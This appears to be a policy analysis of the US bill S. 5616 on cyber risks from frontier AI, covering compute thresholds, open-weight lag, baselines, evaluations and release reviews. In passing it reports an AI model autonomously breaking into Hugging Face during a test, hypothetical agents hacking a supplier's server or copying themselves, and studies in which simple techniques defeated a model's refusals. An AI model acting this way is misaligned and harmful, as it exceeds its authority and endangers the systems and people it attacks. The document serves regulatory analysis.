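Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones, which helps a regulator. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps volunteers release a virus, but a laboratory can let a model attack a simulated company. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test has limits, since nobody defends the network and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, but an agency can still use the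 results to make a decision. The ease of testing makes cyber a better candidate for regulation than its critics allow, provided that the bill specifies which attacks matter.

### Does training compute track hacking skill?

The framework would have applied its cyber safeguards only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are evidence against relying on that threshold. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built both on the same base model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to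 delay releasing its weights by two weeks.

A law that counted only pre-training would have given GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same figure. If it also counted later training, it would have distinguished them only if the extra training pushed the total over the threshold.

MIRI had raised a related problem in 2024. Training keeps getting more efficient, so the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that rate held, a developer could match a 10^26 model of April 2024 with 5×10^25 operations by December 2024, the same amount used for Model B, the hypothetical model that specializes in finding flaws. By December 2026, after four halvings, about 6×10^24 would be enough. The rate describes language models in general and may be different for hacking, but a threshold that stays at 10^26 will miss increasingly capable models. MIRI wanted the oversight body to be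 able to change the threshold quickly.

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model costs to use. When AISI ran its simulated attack, each full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack as the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

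As MIRI conceded, nobody can know a model's abilities before it is trained, so compute remains useful for early warning. A bill could use a compute threshold to decide who must notify the government, and test results to decide what happens at release. This would cover Model B, provided the bill required it to be tested. Requiring a full test of every small company's models would be excessive, so the bill might limit it to models that the developer trained for security work or that do well on a short screening test.

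### The lead over open-weight models

A US law would bind American developers, but Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models. The usefulness of a licence therefore depends partly on how far those models lag behind the best closed models, whose weights are not released. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published for Epoch AI in October, that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

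In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held while the open models had become more capable.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), on short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
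| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on a simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |

The gap in general ability seems to be smaller than the gap in hacking skill. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that overall ability is an imperfect guide to hacking skill.

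Suppose a US agency refuses to license a model in January because of what it can do for hackers. On Lee and Barry's estimate, anyone could download a foreign model with the same hacking ability by July or August, so the refusal would have delayed the danger by about half a year. The delay might be longer if foreign developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones, since they could not use the answers of an unreleased model. There would be no delay if a foreign developer took the lead.

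The half-year gap is useful if defenders use it to prepare, and AISI describes it as preparation time for those with access to the best closed models. If the agency withholds model A from everyone, defenders get an equivalent model on the same day as attackers. A licence restricted to vetted customers, which the framework allowed, would let defenders use the delay to fix flaws in their systems.

Some commentators doubt that restrictions achieve even this much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries) that organizations should prepare for attackers with these capabilities. ORF Middle East criticizes access lists because nobody can predict the next victim. Only a few hundred approved organizations could use the most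 cyber-capable American models, so open models might be the only realistic option for most countries and companies that want to defend themselves.

The critics are right that a US licence cannot keep this skill from attackers for long, but it can still affect how easily they get it during the months when American models are ahead. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI also reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

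Only cooperation with other countries, above all China, could make the delay much longer. The four senators had hoped their framework would be a basis for international coordination. Z.ai's decision to hold back its weights for two weeks shows that a Chinese developer can also see the danger, although that is a short time to repair the world's software.

### What a bill on cyber would have to specify

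A bill that kept cyber on the list would first have to define the term. The definition should state whether it covers cyber misuse, autonomous cyberattacks, or both. Theft of model weights needs a separate provision.

The bill would also need a severity threshold. It could cover models that give substantial help in disabling critical infrastructure or in attacking many organizations at once. Attacks on many organizations matter because a gang that locks the records of fifty clinics may do as much harm as one that shuts down a single power station. A model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails would fall below the threshold, and other laws could cover it.

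Finally, the bill would need a baseline, the level of ability against which officials measure what the model adds. It should set the date of the comparison and state whether the baseline includes foreign models that anyone can download. Including them would let an American developer release its model once a foreign rival has caught up. Otherwise, officials could keep the American model off the market while attackers use a free equivalent. The December 2024 bill, S. 5616, included a baseline.

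## December 2024: which models S. 5616 covered and how it would measure cyber risk

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* on December 19, 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Hassan, who had chaired the September 2023 hearing. Their bill put the April framework into legal text and added radiological threats, so the list covered all CBRN weapons as well as cyber threats. King's statement in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) still named only the four threats from April.

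In its press release, Senator Hassan's office described the bill as limited to models "still yet to be developed". That was true for only two months, until xAI released Grok-3. By then the bill had already expired, because the two-year Congress ended in early January 2025.

### Which models the bill covered

Under section 3 of the text published by the U.S. Senate, a covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and be accessible to users in the United States. It also had to be either general-purpose or built to produce outputs about "cyber capabilities", nuclear development, radioactive materials, chemistry or biology.

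Model A, the hypothetical general-purpose model, would be covered once Americans could use it. Model B, the smaller model specialized in finding software flaws, would still fall below the threshold.

In April the senators had written "cybersecurity" where the bill has "cyber capabilities". Under the April wording, a company that trained a huge model only to break into foreign networks could have argued that it was not building a cybersecurity product. Under the bill's wording, it could hardly deny that the model's outputs related to cyber capabilities. The change would seldom matter, because a model above the threshold is nearly always general-purpose.

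The condition about American users was new, and it extends the bill to foreign models. The bill would cover a Chinese model above the threshold as soon as Americans could download it, although a US agency would struggle to make the developer comply.

The condition also conflicts with the bill's timing, because developers would have to evaluate a covered model before releasing it, when nobody outside the company has access to it. A court would probably include models that a developer intends to release, since otherwise the evaluation requirement would never apply. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company keeps for its own engineers. Those engineers are arguably users in the United States, but the bill requires an evaluation only before the developer gives outsiders access. An evaluation at that point may come too late to prevent an autonomous cyberattack like the one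 in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The bill also counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model (trains a finished model further for a particular purpose) as a developer. Suppose A's developer publishes its weights and a security firm with five employees trains A on hacking exercises. The firm would have the same duties as the company that paid for the original training run. If the firm had instead started from a model trained with 8×10^25 operations and added 10^24, it would have had no duties, even if the result were better at hacking. The senators wrote in the same bill that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but this rule might have done so.

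### A threshold only Congress could change

S. 5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on what models could do to create CBRN or cyber risks. The secretary could therefore have proposed a lower compute threshold for models built for hacking, which would have covered B, or a test of ability instead of a compute threshold.

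The bill calls this provision an "alternate definition", but a recommendation would not have changed the definition unless Congress passed another law. Executive Order 14110 was more flexible because the Secretary of Commerce could replace its test without asking Congress. According to the text on GovInfo, the order's rules for cloud companies used 10^26 operations, together with the size of the computing cluster, as a provisional sign that a model could help with malicious cyber activity.

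Models' cyber abilities could change a lot in the two years between recommendations. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks would become about 34 times longer in two years, so models could go from completing an hour's work to completing most of a working week's. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The secretary could have reported more often, but Congress would still have had to act on each report.

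### "Cyber" without a definition

The bill defines "alien", "person" and "red-teaming" but not "cyber risk", although most of the developers' duties depend on that term. The wording also varies between sections.

| Wording | Where it appears | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | Findings | No duty, though a court might use it to interpret the rest |
| Cyber capabilities | Definition of a covered model | Which specialized models the bill covers |
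| Cybersecurity threats | Purposes of the review office | What the office oversees |
| Cyber threat | Baseline risk | What people can already do |
| Cyber risks | Red-teaming, evaluation and rubrics | What developers must test for and reduce |
| Cyber risks to national security | Power to prohibit a release | Which models officials can block |
| Cybersecurity standards | Section 7 | How developers protect model weights |

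An email that tricks an employee into revealing a password is plainly a cybersecurity threat, and it creates a cyber risk for the company that receives it. A developer might therefore have to test whether its model writes such emails, though it might not if a court relied on the findings, which mention cyber weapons. Whether the email creates a risk to national security may depend on whether the company is a florist or a power grid operator, so this harm would seldom justify blocking the model.

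"Cyber risks" could also include unintended harm. For example, a hospital might ask Model A to write its appointment system, and A might leave a flaw that lets strangers read patient records. A's output would make the hospital less secure, even though no attacker had used A. The senators were concerned about terrorists and hostile states, so they probably did not mean to include careless programming, but their wording does not exclude it.

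S. 5616 does not adopt the cybersecurity definitions that Congress could have borrowed from the U.S. Code, although it does borrow definitions of "alien" and "executive agency" from other laws. The Code's *Definitions* (2024), which govern the work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describe a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system or the information in it. The definition excludes conduct protected by the First Amendment, which partly answers the free speech objection to licensing. A "cybersecurity risk" includes weaknesses in a system as well as threats to it. These definitions apply only to their own part of the Code.

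Borrowing them would have solved only part of the problem, because the existing definition of a threat has no minimum severity. Developers would have known what kind of harm to look for but not how serious it had to be.

Supporters of the bill emphasized different cyber risks. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed protection from "AI-supported" CBRN and cyber threats, which suggests misuse of AI. ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* pointed to provisions to protect the models themselves from foreign cyberattacks. Both descriptions were accurate, but they referred to different sections of the bill.

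### A "take-home test"

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by a new under secretary. The under secretary would design an evaluation in coordination with eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The developer would run the evaluation before releasing a model and send the results to the office. The sponsors' press release called the evaluation a "take-home test".

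Under S. 5616, the office had to be set up within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the evaluation had to be ready within a year. That could have left the staff about six months to write a test for five kinds of threat.

Letting developers test their own models is practical because they know how to run them and do not have to hand over the weights. But developers also want their models to pass, and testers who give a model poor instructions or stop after one failed attempt will find less hacking ability than testers who keep trying. The under secretary would have had to specify how hard testers must try, for example by setting a minimum number of attempts and requiring testers to use the hacking tools an attacker would use.

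The evaluation had to include a way to assess whether a model could produce outputs that increased the listed risks above a baseline. It also had to work for examining features of the model such as its weights and the types of data used to train it. For example, officials could have asked whether A's developer had trained it on a large collection of working attack programs.

Under the bill, the under secretary could not require developers to test for any other risk in the evaluation. That excluded bias and disinformation, which the senators had already left to other proposals, and much of what MIRI had asked for in May. The evaluation would cover a model manipulating one of its developer's employees only if the manipulation was part of something like a cyberattack. The office had to study new risks and report on them to Congress, but the first study was not due until three years after the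 bill became law.

Because the evaluation focuses on outputs, it leaves out model security. It fits autonomous cyberattacks better, since an AI agent attacks by producing commands, which are outputs. However, the baseline is difficult to apply to these attacks because it concerns what "a person" can do.

### Model A against three baselines

The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This person may still have the internet, ordinary hacking tools and any AI model below the threshold.

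In the invented test, this baseline is 15 successes per 100. Model A raises the number to 30, an increase of 15.

| Comparison | Successes without A | Successes with A | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 30 | 25 | 6.0 |
| Models below the threshold (S. 5616) | 15 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Above-threshold models already on sale | 28 | 30 | 2 | 1.07 |

If officials worried about any increase above 10, A would concern them under the bill's baseline but not in a comparison with its rivals. The bill rules out comparing A with its rivals because they are covered models too. It sets no threshold for too large an increase, so the under secretary could have chosen 10, 20 or no fixed number.

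The under secretary would also have had to choose whether to measure added risk as an absolute increase or a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio, dividing the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the baseline probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute increases, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

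The absolute increase is more useful, provided that it measures harm rather than the number of successful attacks. For example, if a model raises the number of successful attacks on florists' websites from 40 to 60 per 100 attempts, and each causes $10,000 in damage, the extra damage is $200,000 per 100 attempts. If the model also raises the number of successful attacks on power grids from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100 attempts, and each causes $10 billion in damage, the extra damage is $1 billion per 100 attempts. A count of successful attacks would make the increase for florists look 200 times larger than the increase for power grids, although the extra damage to florists is far smaller.

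As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, safety specialists traditionally define risk by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. S. 5616 instead measures baseline "risk" by a person's ability to create a threat, which leaves out how much damage the threat would do and whether anyone would want to carry it out.

### Should the comparison include rival models?

AI companies already face this choice in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published policies considered competitors' models in some way. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, might relax their safeguards if a competitor had an equally capable model with weaker ones. They reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another.

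The danger is that risk grows in small steps. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, starting with Model A, and each model adds 2 successes per 100 to the previous best. Model A brings the number to 30, and the tenth model brings it to 48. Each model looks almost harmless compared with the one before it. Measured against the bill's baseline of 15, however, the increase grows from 15 for Model A to 33 for the tenth model, and officials would notice. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same pattern, in which every model seems safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

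Williams and colleagues also urge caution because a company can seldom be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. A second dangerous model may also add risk even if it is no better than the first, because more people will use it or because an attacker can combine the two. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

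But the bill's baseline can also rise, because it includes AI models below the threshold, which keep improving as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that in two years these models help 25 out of 100 amateurs break in, and a new frontier model helps 40. The increase would still be 15, although many more break-ins would succeed than before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects to any comparison with earlier AI systems instead of people working without AI, because it can make growing harm look like acceptable progress. The bill did not specify when officials should measure the baseline or how often they should update it.

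The bill has a more serious flaw in how it treats models that anyone can download. Suppose a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that helps 28 out of 100 amateurs break in. If it was trained with 9×10^25 operations, it falls below the threshold and counts towards the baseline, so A adds only 2. If it was trained with 1.1×10^26, it is a covered model, the baseline stays at 15, and A adds 15. Attackers can use the foreign model in both cases. The result for A would depend on a small difference in how much computation the foreign developer used, which it might not have disclosed.

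*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying only on existing models as a baseline, but notes that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, whereas nobody can effectively withdraw published weights. The bill was therefore right to leave closed rivals out of the baseline, since the government could restrict them too. But it should have included downloadable models of any size, because attackers will have those whatever an American agency decides about A.

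### Choosing the people and the task

The bill refers to the ability of "a person", which it defines as an individual or an entity. That could include a teenager, a criminal gang or possibly a foreign intelligence service. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes companies' policies for often failing to specify the kind of attacker. Since models help amateurs and experts in different ways, the under secretary would probably have needed a separate baseline for each.

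The difficulty of the task matters as much. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people with different levels of skill on three complete attacks. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The differences between the groups were generally too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

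That result is reassuring about those models, but less so about those of late 2026, which are far more capable. It also illustrates a problem with test design. The measured increase is zero if a practice network is so easy that everyone gets in, or so hard that nobody does, however much the model helped along the way. A developer would pass most easily with a very hard or very easy test, which is a good reason for the government to set it. Officials could also give credit for completing part of an attack, so that the test would register the help from a model that gets people through nine steps out of ten.

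RAND's comparison group had no AI, so its results would not have provided the baseline in S. 5616. Under the bill, the comparison group would need access to models below the threshold but not to those above it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes how hard it is to enforce this separation. Search engines now include AI, and participants may ask a commercial model for help at home. If half of the comparison group secretly used commercial models above the threshold, its successes would rise from 15 to about 21.5 per 100. A's measured increase would then fall from 15 to 8.5, making A look safer.

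The choice of baseline also affects how many people the test needs. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily move the result by 11 or 12 points, so an increase of 15 points would stand out but an increase of 2 would be indistinguishable from zero. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 120 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%, and about 8,000 per group to detect a rise from 28% to 30%. A developer could run the smaller test for every new model but would struggle to run the larger one.

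This approach does not work well for an autonomous cyberattack, because no person is creating the threat and a person's ability without the model is therefore the wrong comparison. The bill would have let the under secretary measure how often an unsupervised agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, and treat any such attack as an increase in risk, but it would not have required this.

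### Marking the test

The bill also required the under secretary to establish "standardized rubrics", or marking schemes, for the results and send them to Congress within a year of the bill becoming law. The rubrics would be used to assess whether a developer had given its model sufficient safeguards against outputs that pose the listed risks. The baseline, by contrast, would show how much a model could add to those risks.

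Common rubrics would have made it harder for officials to treat two similar models differently. If the office had published the rubrics, developers could also have predicted the outcome, but the bill only required the office to give them to Congress. The senators did not set a pass mark or explain what "sufficient" meant.

The rubrics would also need to account for how people will get the model. With its refusals in place, Model A helps only 8 out of 100 amateurs succeed, while 15 succeed with weaker models. Its safeguards are sufficient by that measure, because an attacker would do better with a weaker model. They would not be sufficient if the developer published the weights, because users could then remove the refusals. The bill treats both kinds of release as deployment, so the under secretary could have written separate rubrics for them, but the bill did not require this.

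### Red-teaming during development

The evaluation came at the end of development, but the bill also required standards that would apply earlier. Within a year, the under secretary, together with NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Energy, had to issue standards for "red-teaming practices and other appropriate techniques". Developers would have had to follow the standards and report on how they carried them out, though the sponsors' press release presented this as help for developers in identifying best practices.

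The standards could address only ways to reduce CBRN and cyber risks while a model was being developed and trained, including during the selection of training data. A cyber standard might require testers to try every few weeks during training to get the model to write a working exploit. It might also require the developer to remove exploits from the training data, but a model trained without them may be worse at helping a hospital find the weak point in its own login page.

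These standards could have dealt with autonomous cyberattacks better than the evaluation could. The bill's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". That covers an agent breaking into a supplier's server when told to speed up a database. Testers would also look for such behavior while the model was still inside the company.

S. 5616 still left gaps because it limited its standards to listed risks. Executive Order 14110 had asked developers to report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. Under the bill, the standards could require a test for self-copying only if officials counted self-copying as a cyber risk. Officials could reasonably have done so for a model that breaks into another company's server and copies itself there. That would be harder to justify for a model that copies itself to a machine it already has permission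 to use, although its developer might also lose control of it.

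## December 2024: government review, power to prohibit release, and reporting

Under S. 5616, developers would test their own models, but the government could then stop a release. Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented general-purpose model, plans to sell access to A through its own servers. With A's refusals in place, 8 out of 100 amateurs break into the practice network, compared with the baseline of 15. The developer sends these results to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with written notice that it wants to release A.

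### From notice to appeal

In the text published by the U.S. Senate, the under secretary who heads the office "may initiate a review" after receiving the notice. If the under secretary does not, A goes on sale without any official having assessed the results.

In a review, officials would score the results with the office's rubrics and decide whether the developer had done enough to keep A from producing outputs that pose CBRN or cyber risks. They would also check that the developer had met the bill's other requirements. They could demand further materials, such as records of the amateurs' attempts. The bill leaves unclear whether "materials" includes access to A itself, which would let officials repeat the test.

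The under secretary could prohibit a release only after a review found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security. A prohibition would be hard to justify for A while its refusals stay in place. If the developer wanted to publish A's weights instead, the under secretary would have good grounds to prohibit it, because users could remove the refusals.

The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review, perhaps offering to keep the weights on its own servers after all. The under secretary would have to conduct this review and give it priority. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who could confirm or change the decision.

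The table shows the latest day for each step if the developer responds to every refusal on the day it arrives.

| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Office accepts the developer's notice | 0 |
| Office finishes its review | 90 |
| Developer learns the result | 95 |
| Office finishes a second review | 185 |
| Developer learns the second result | 190 |
| Secretary of Commerce decides an appeal | 280 |

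The first 90 days start when the office accepts the notice. The bill sets no deadline for acceptance, so an office with a backlog could gain time by delaying it. The office can prohibit a release only if it announces the result within the five-day limit. If it sent its letter on the sixth day, the developer could argue that it was free to release A.

The whole procedure could take about nine months. Lee and Barry estimate the open-weight lag at six to seven months, so attackers might have a free equivalent of A before the Secretary had decided. The developer could save about three months by appealing immediately instead of asking for a second review. The appeal would stay within the same department, because the Secretary is the under secretary's superior. The bill gives the developer no appeal to a court, although American law usually lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in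 court.

### Release without a licence

Unlike the licence proposed in April, S. 5616 would have let a developer release a model once it had completed the evaluation and sent its notice, unless the under secretary prohibited the release. In its press release, Senator Hassan's office called this a "presumption of approval", a phrase that does not appear in the bill.

S. 5616 would differ most from a licensing system if the office had too much work. Epoch AI's projection for 2027 to 2030 implies roughly 57 new models above the compute threshold each year. If the office reviewed them all and took the full 90 days each time, it would have about 14 reviews under way at any time. If it had staff for only five, the other models would have to wait under a licensing system, and their developers would complain to Congress. Under S. 5616, the office would let those models through without a review.

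The office had to report each year how many reviews it had conducted and how they ended, but not how many notices it had received. Congress therefore might not notice if the office left some new models unreviewed. A report of 20 reviews and no prohibitions, for example, could mean that the office had examined every new model or only a third of them.

The senators also dropped the tiers they had proposed in April, which would have let officials license a riskier model for vetted customers only. S. 5616 lets the under secretary prohibit "deployment" but does not mention conditions. An official who was content for A to run on the developer's servers but did not want its weights published could prohibit the planned release, explain why, and wait for the developer to propose a safer plan. If the developer later decided to publish the weights anyway, it would probably have to evaluate A again and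 send a new notice, because the bill counts any action to release a model as deployment.

A prohibition would cover only access from outside the company, so the model could still run inside it and might carry out an autonomous cyberattack there.

### Whether a developer had to wait

Neither section 8 nor section 9 of the bill requires a developer to wait for a review to finish before releasing a covered model. Section 8 requires an evaluation and a notice from anyone "seeking to deploy" such a model, and section 9 forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited. A developer that has supplied its evaluation could therefore send the notice on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday, before the under secretary has issued any prohibition.

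The senators probably expected developers to wait. They called the procedure a "pre-deployment review", and their press release said the under secretary would have "a 90-day window" for it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* described the window as something developers would have to provide. A court might consider the words "pre-deployment review", but it would be reluctant to create a duty to wait that Congress had not written, especially when a breach could cost $1 million a day.

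The gap matters most for open-weight models. If model A runs on the developer's servers and the under secretary prohibits it on day 90, the developer can cut off its customers' access, and would have to, because each further day of service arguably counts as providing access to a prohibited model. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies by then, and the bill gives officials no way to recover them.

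The Secretary of Commerce could have closed the gap through regulations. Section 8(e) would let the Secretary set "timelines for the requirements under this section", which include the evaluation and the notice, so the Secretary could have required developers to send their notice at least 100 days before release. If the office accepted the notice within five days, that would leave time for a review and the five days for announcing the result.

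Section 5(f) offers a weaker basis. It would give the under secretary a year to issue regulations implementing the section on reviews. The under secretary could argue that implementing the section requires a pause, because a review before deployment is pointless if developers can deploy first. A developer would reply that Congress set deadlines for the office and could have set one for developers too. Judges would have to settle this for themselves, because the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws in June 2024.

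A fixed waiting period would be easier to defend than requiring developers to wait until the office clears their models. Requiring clearance would in effect be licensing, which the senators had dropped. A fixed period would end even if the office did nothing.

The regulation would also have been optional, because under section 8(e) the Secretary "may" issue one. A Secretary who wanted models to reach the market quickly could have left the gap open. The bill would have been safer if it had barred a developer from releasing a model until 95 days after the office accepted the developer's notice, unless the office finished its review sooner.

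### The office and its cyber specialists

The president would have appointed the under secretary with the Senate's consent. The bill required the under secretary to have experience in national security but did not require experience in AI. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

Each of the eight agencies named in the bill would have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. They included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), so the office would have had at least two people from agencies that deal with cyberattacks every day. It could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on recruitment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. The office could have made fewer of these appointments and hired more people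 under the ordinary rules, although the Center for AI Policy described the provision as a team of 50 technical experts.

The two cyber agencies had different roles:

| Task | CISA | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the evaluation | Consulted | Consulted |
| Red-teaming standards | Consulted | No stated role |
| Standards for protecting model weights | In charge | Consulted |
| Reviewing a particular model | If the under secretary chose | If the under secretary chose |

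The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it is well placed to judge whether a model's hacking abilities would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Oddly, the bill gave the agency no stated role in the red-teaming standards and let the under secretary decide whether a model posed a cyber risk to national security without consulting it.

MeriTalk also reported that the sponsors compared their reviews to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The departments on that committee decide together, whereas the under secretary would consult other agencies and decide alone. That would be faster and make one person answerable for the result, but it would also let that person overrule the specialists.

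The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but the office would have received nothing until Congress passed a separate spending law. The bill did not specify whether the $50 million was for one year or several. Employing 50 specialists at $300,000 each a year in salary and overheads would cost $15 million a year, so the money would last a little over three years, with nothing left for computers or practice networks. None of it was for CISA, which would have had to write its security standards with its existing budget.

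The bill would also have let NIST give the office and developers technical help through its AI Safety Institute. President Biden's administration had created that institute without an act of Congress, so the bill would have recognized it in law. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FedScoop later reported that Congress had still not formally authorized it.

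### Protecting the weights

Section 7 of S. 5616 would require CISA to develop or identify standards for safeguarding model weights and "other sensitive information", working with the NSA, NIST and the under secretary. Developers would have to follow the standards and report on their compliance, and the office could set up ways to check those reports. Senator Angus King described the aim as protection against "cyber breaches and intellectual property theft".

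A developer could do well on the cyber evaluation but protect its model's weights badly. Suppose the model reliably refuses harmful requests, but its weights sit on a server that any of the company's 2,000 employees can open with a password. A spy would need only one of those passwords to copy the weights.

Officials might discover the weak server during a review, because they had to check compliance with the whole bill. But they could prohibit A's release only for the risks that the model posed, and they assessed those risks from its outputs. The under secretary could argue that a model which is easy to steal poses a cyber risk, though that would be a strained reading of the bill. The office would have a stronger case for fining the developer, or the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to secure the server. The court might also agree to delay the release until the server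 was secure. Congress could have avoided this problem by making a serious breach of section 7 a separate reason for prohibiting a release.

The senators gave CISA no deadline for these standards, although they gave the under secretary a year for the evaluation and the red-teaming standards. The section might also have applied too late, because the bill covers only models accessible to users in the United States, and a developer could argue that it owed no special protection to an unreleased model. Thieves would have good reason to steal a model before release, when it would give them a lead over everyone else. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run, which suggests that the senators wanted the duty to begin earlier, but they should have written that into section 7.

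Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because a developer that has published A's weights has little reason to guard its own copy. The bill makes no exception for this case, or for small firms that retrain the published weights, but CISA could have written one into the standards.

The bill also did not itself require anyone to report the theft of a model or an autonomous cyberattack by one. For example, a developer that discovered that a foreign government had copied its model would have had to tell the office only if CISA's standards or a later regulation required it. This was a serious omission, because a prompt report could have let officials warn hospitals and power companies.

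### Reports and customer checks

The senators asked four groups for regular information.

| Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|
| Developers | How they apply the red-teaming and security standards, and the evaluation results and notice before release |
| Owners of large data centres | The location of each centre and the owner's name |
| Sellers of advanced chips and computers | How they carry out customer checks |
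| Cloud providers | How they carry out customer checks |

S. 5616 dropped the April framework's duty to notify the government before training. Officials might still have learned of a model during its training from the reports on red-teaming standards, since those standards concerned development, but the timing depended on rules the office had yet to write.

The data centre reports would not have filled the gap. They covered centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to train A in about 23 days at full speed. An official would have known where such a centre was and who owned it, but not whether it was training A, forecasting the weather or standing idle.

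Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to check each foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own a company), and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to identify and report customers or transactions that could pose a national security risk. These requirements could have exposed a foreign gang that rented computers to train its own hacking model.

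However, the gang could easily avoid the checks. The bill counts any company organized under American law as a "United States person", whoever owns it, as well as anyone physically in the United States, whatever their nationality. If the gang set up a company in Delaware and rented the computers in its name, the bill would not require the cloud provider to ask who was behind the company. The checks would have worked better if providers had to ask every large customer about its owners.

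The checks would also have covered many harmless customers. In April, the senators had aimed them at companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power, but the definition of a cloud provider in S. 5616 has no minimum size. A small hosting company would therefore have had to check a bakery in Lyon that rented a server for its website. The under secretary could perhaps have written lighter standards for small orders. A minimum size would have exempted such customers without weakening the checks on anyone able to train a frontier model.

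### Fines and prison

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Center for AI Policy described both the prison term and the fines as penalties for known violations, but the bill requires knowledge only for the prison term, so a developer could be fined for a violation it didn't know it was committing.

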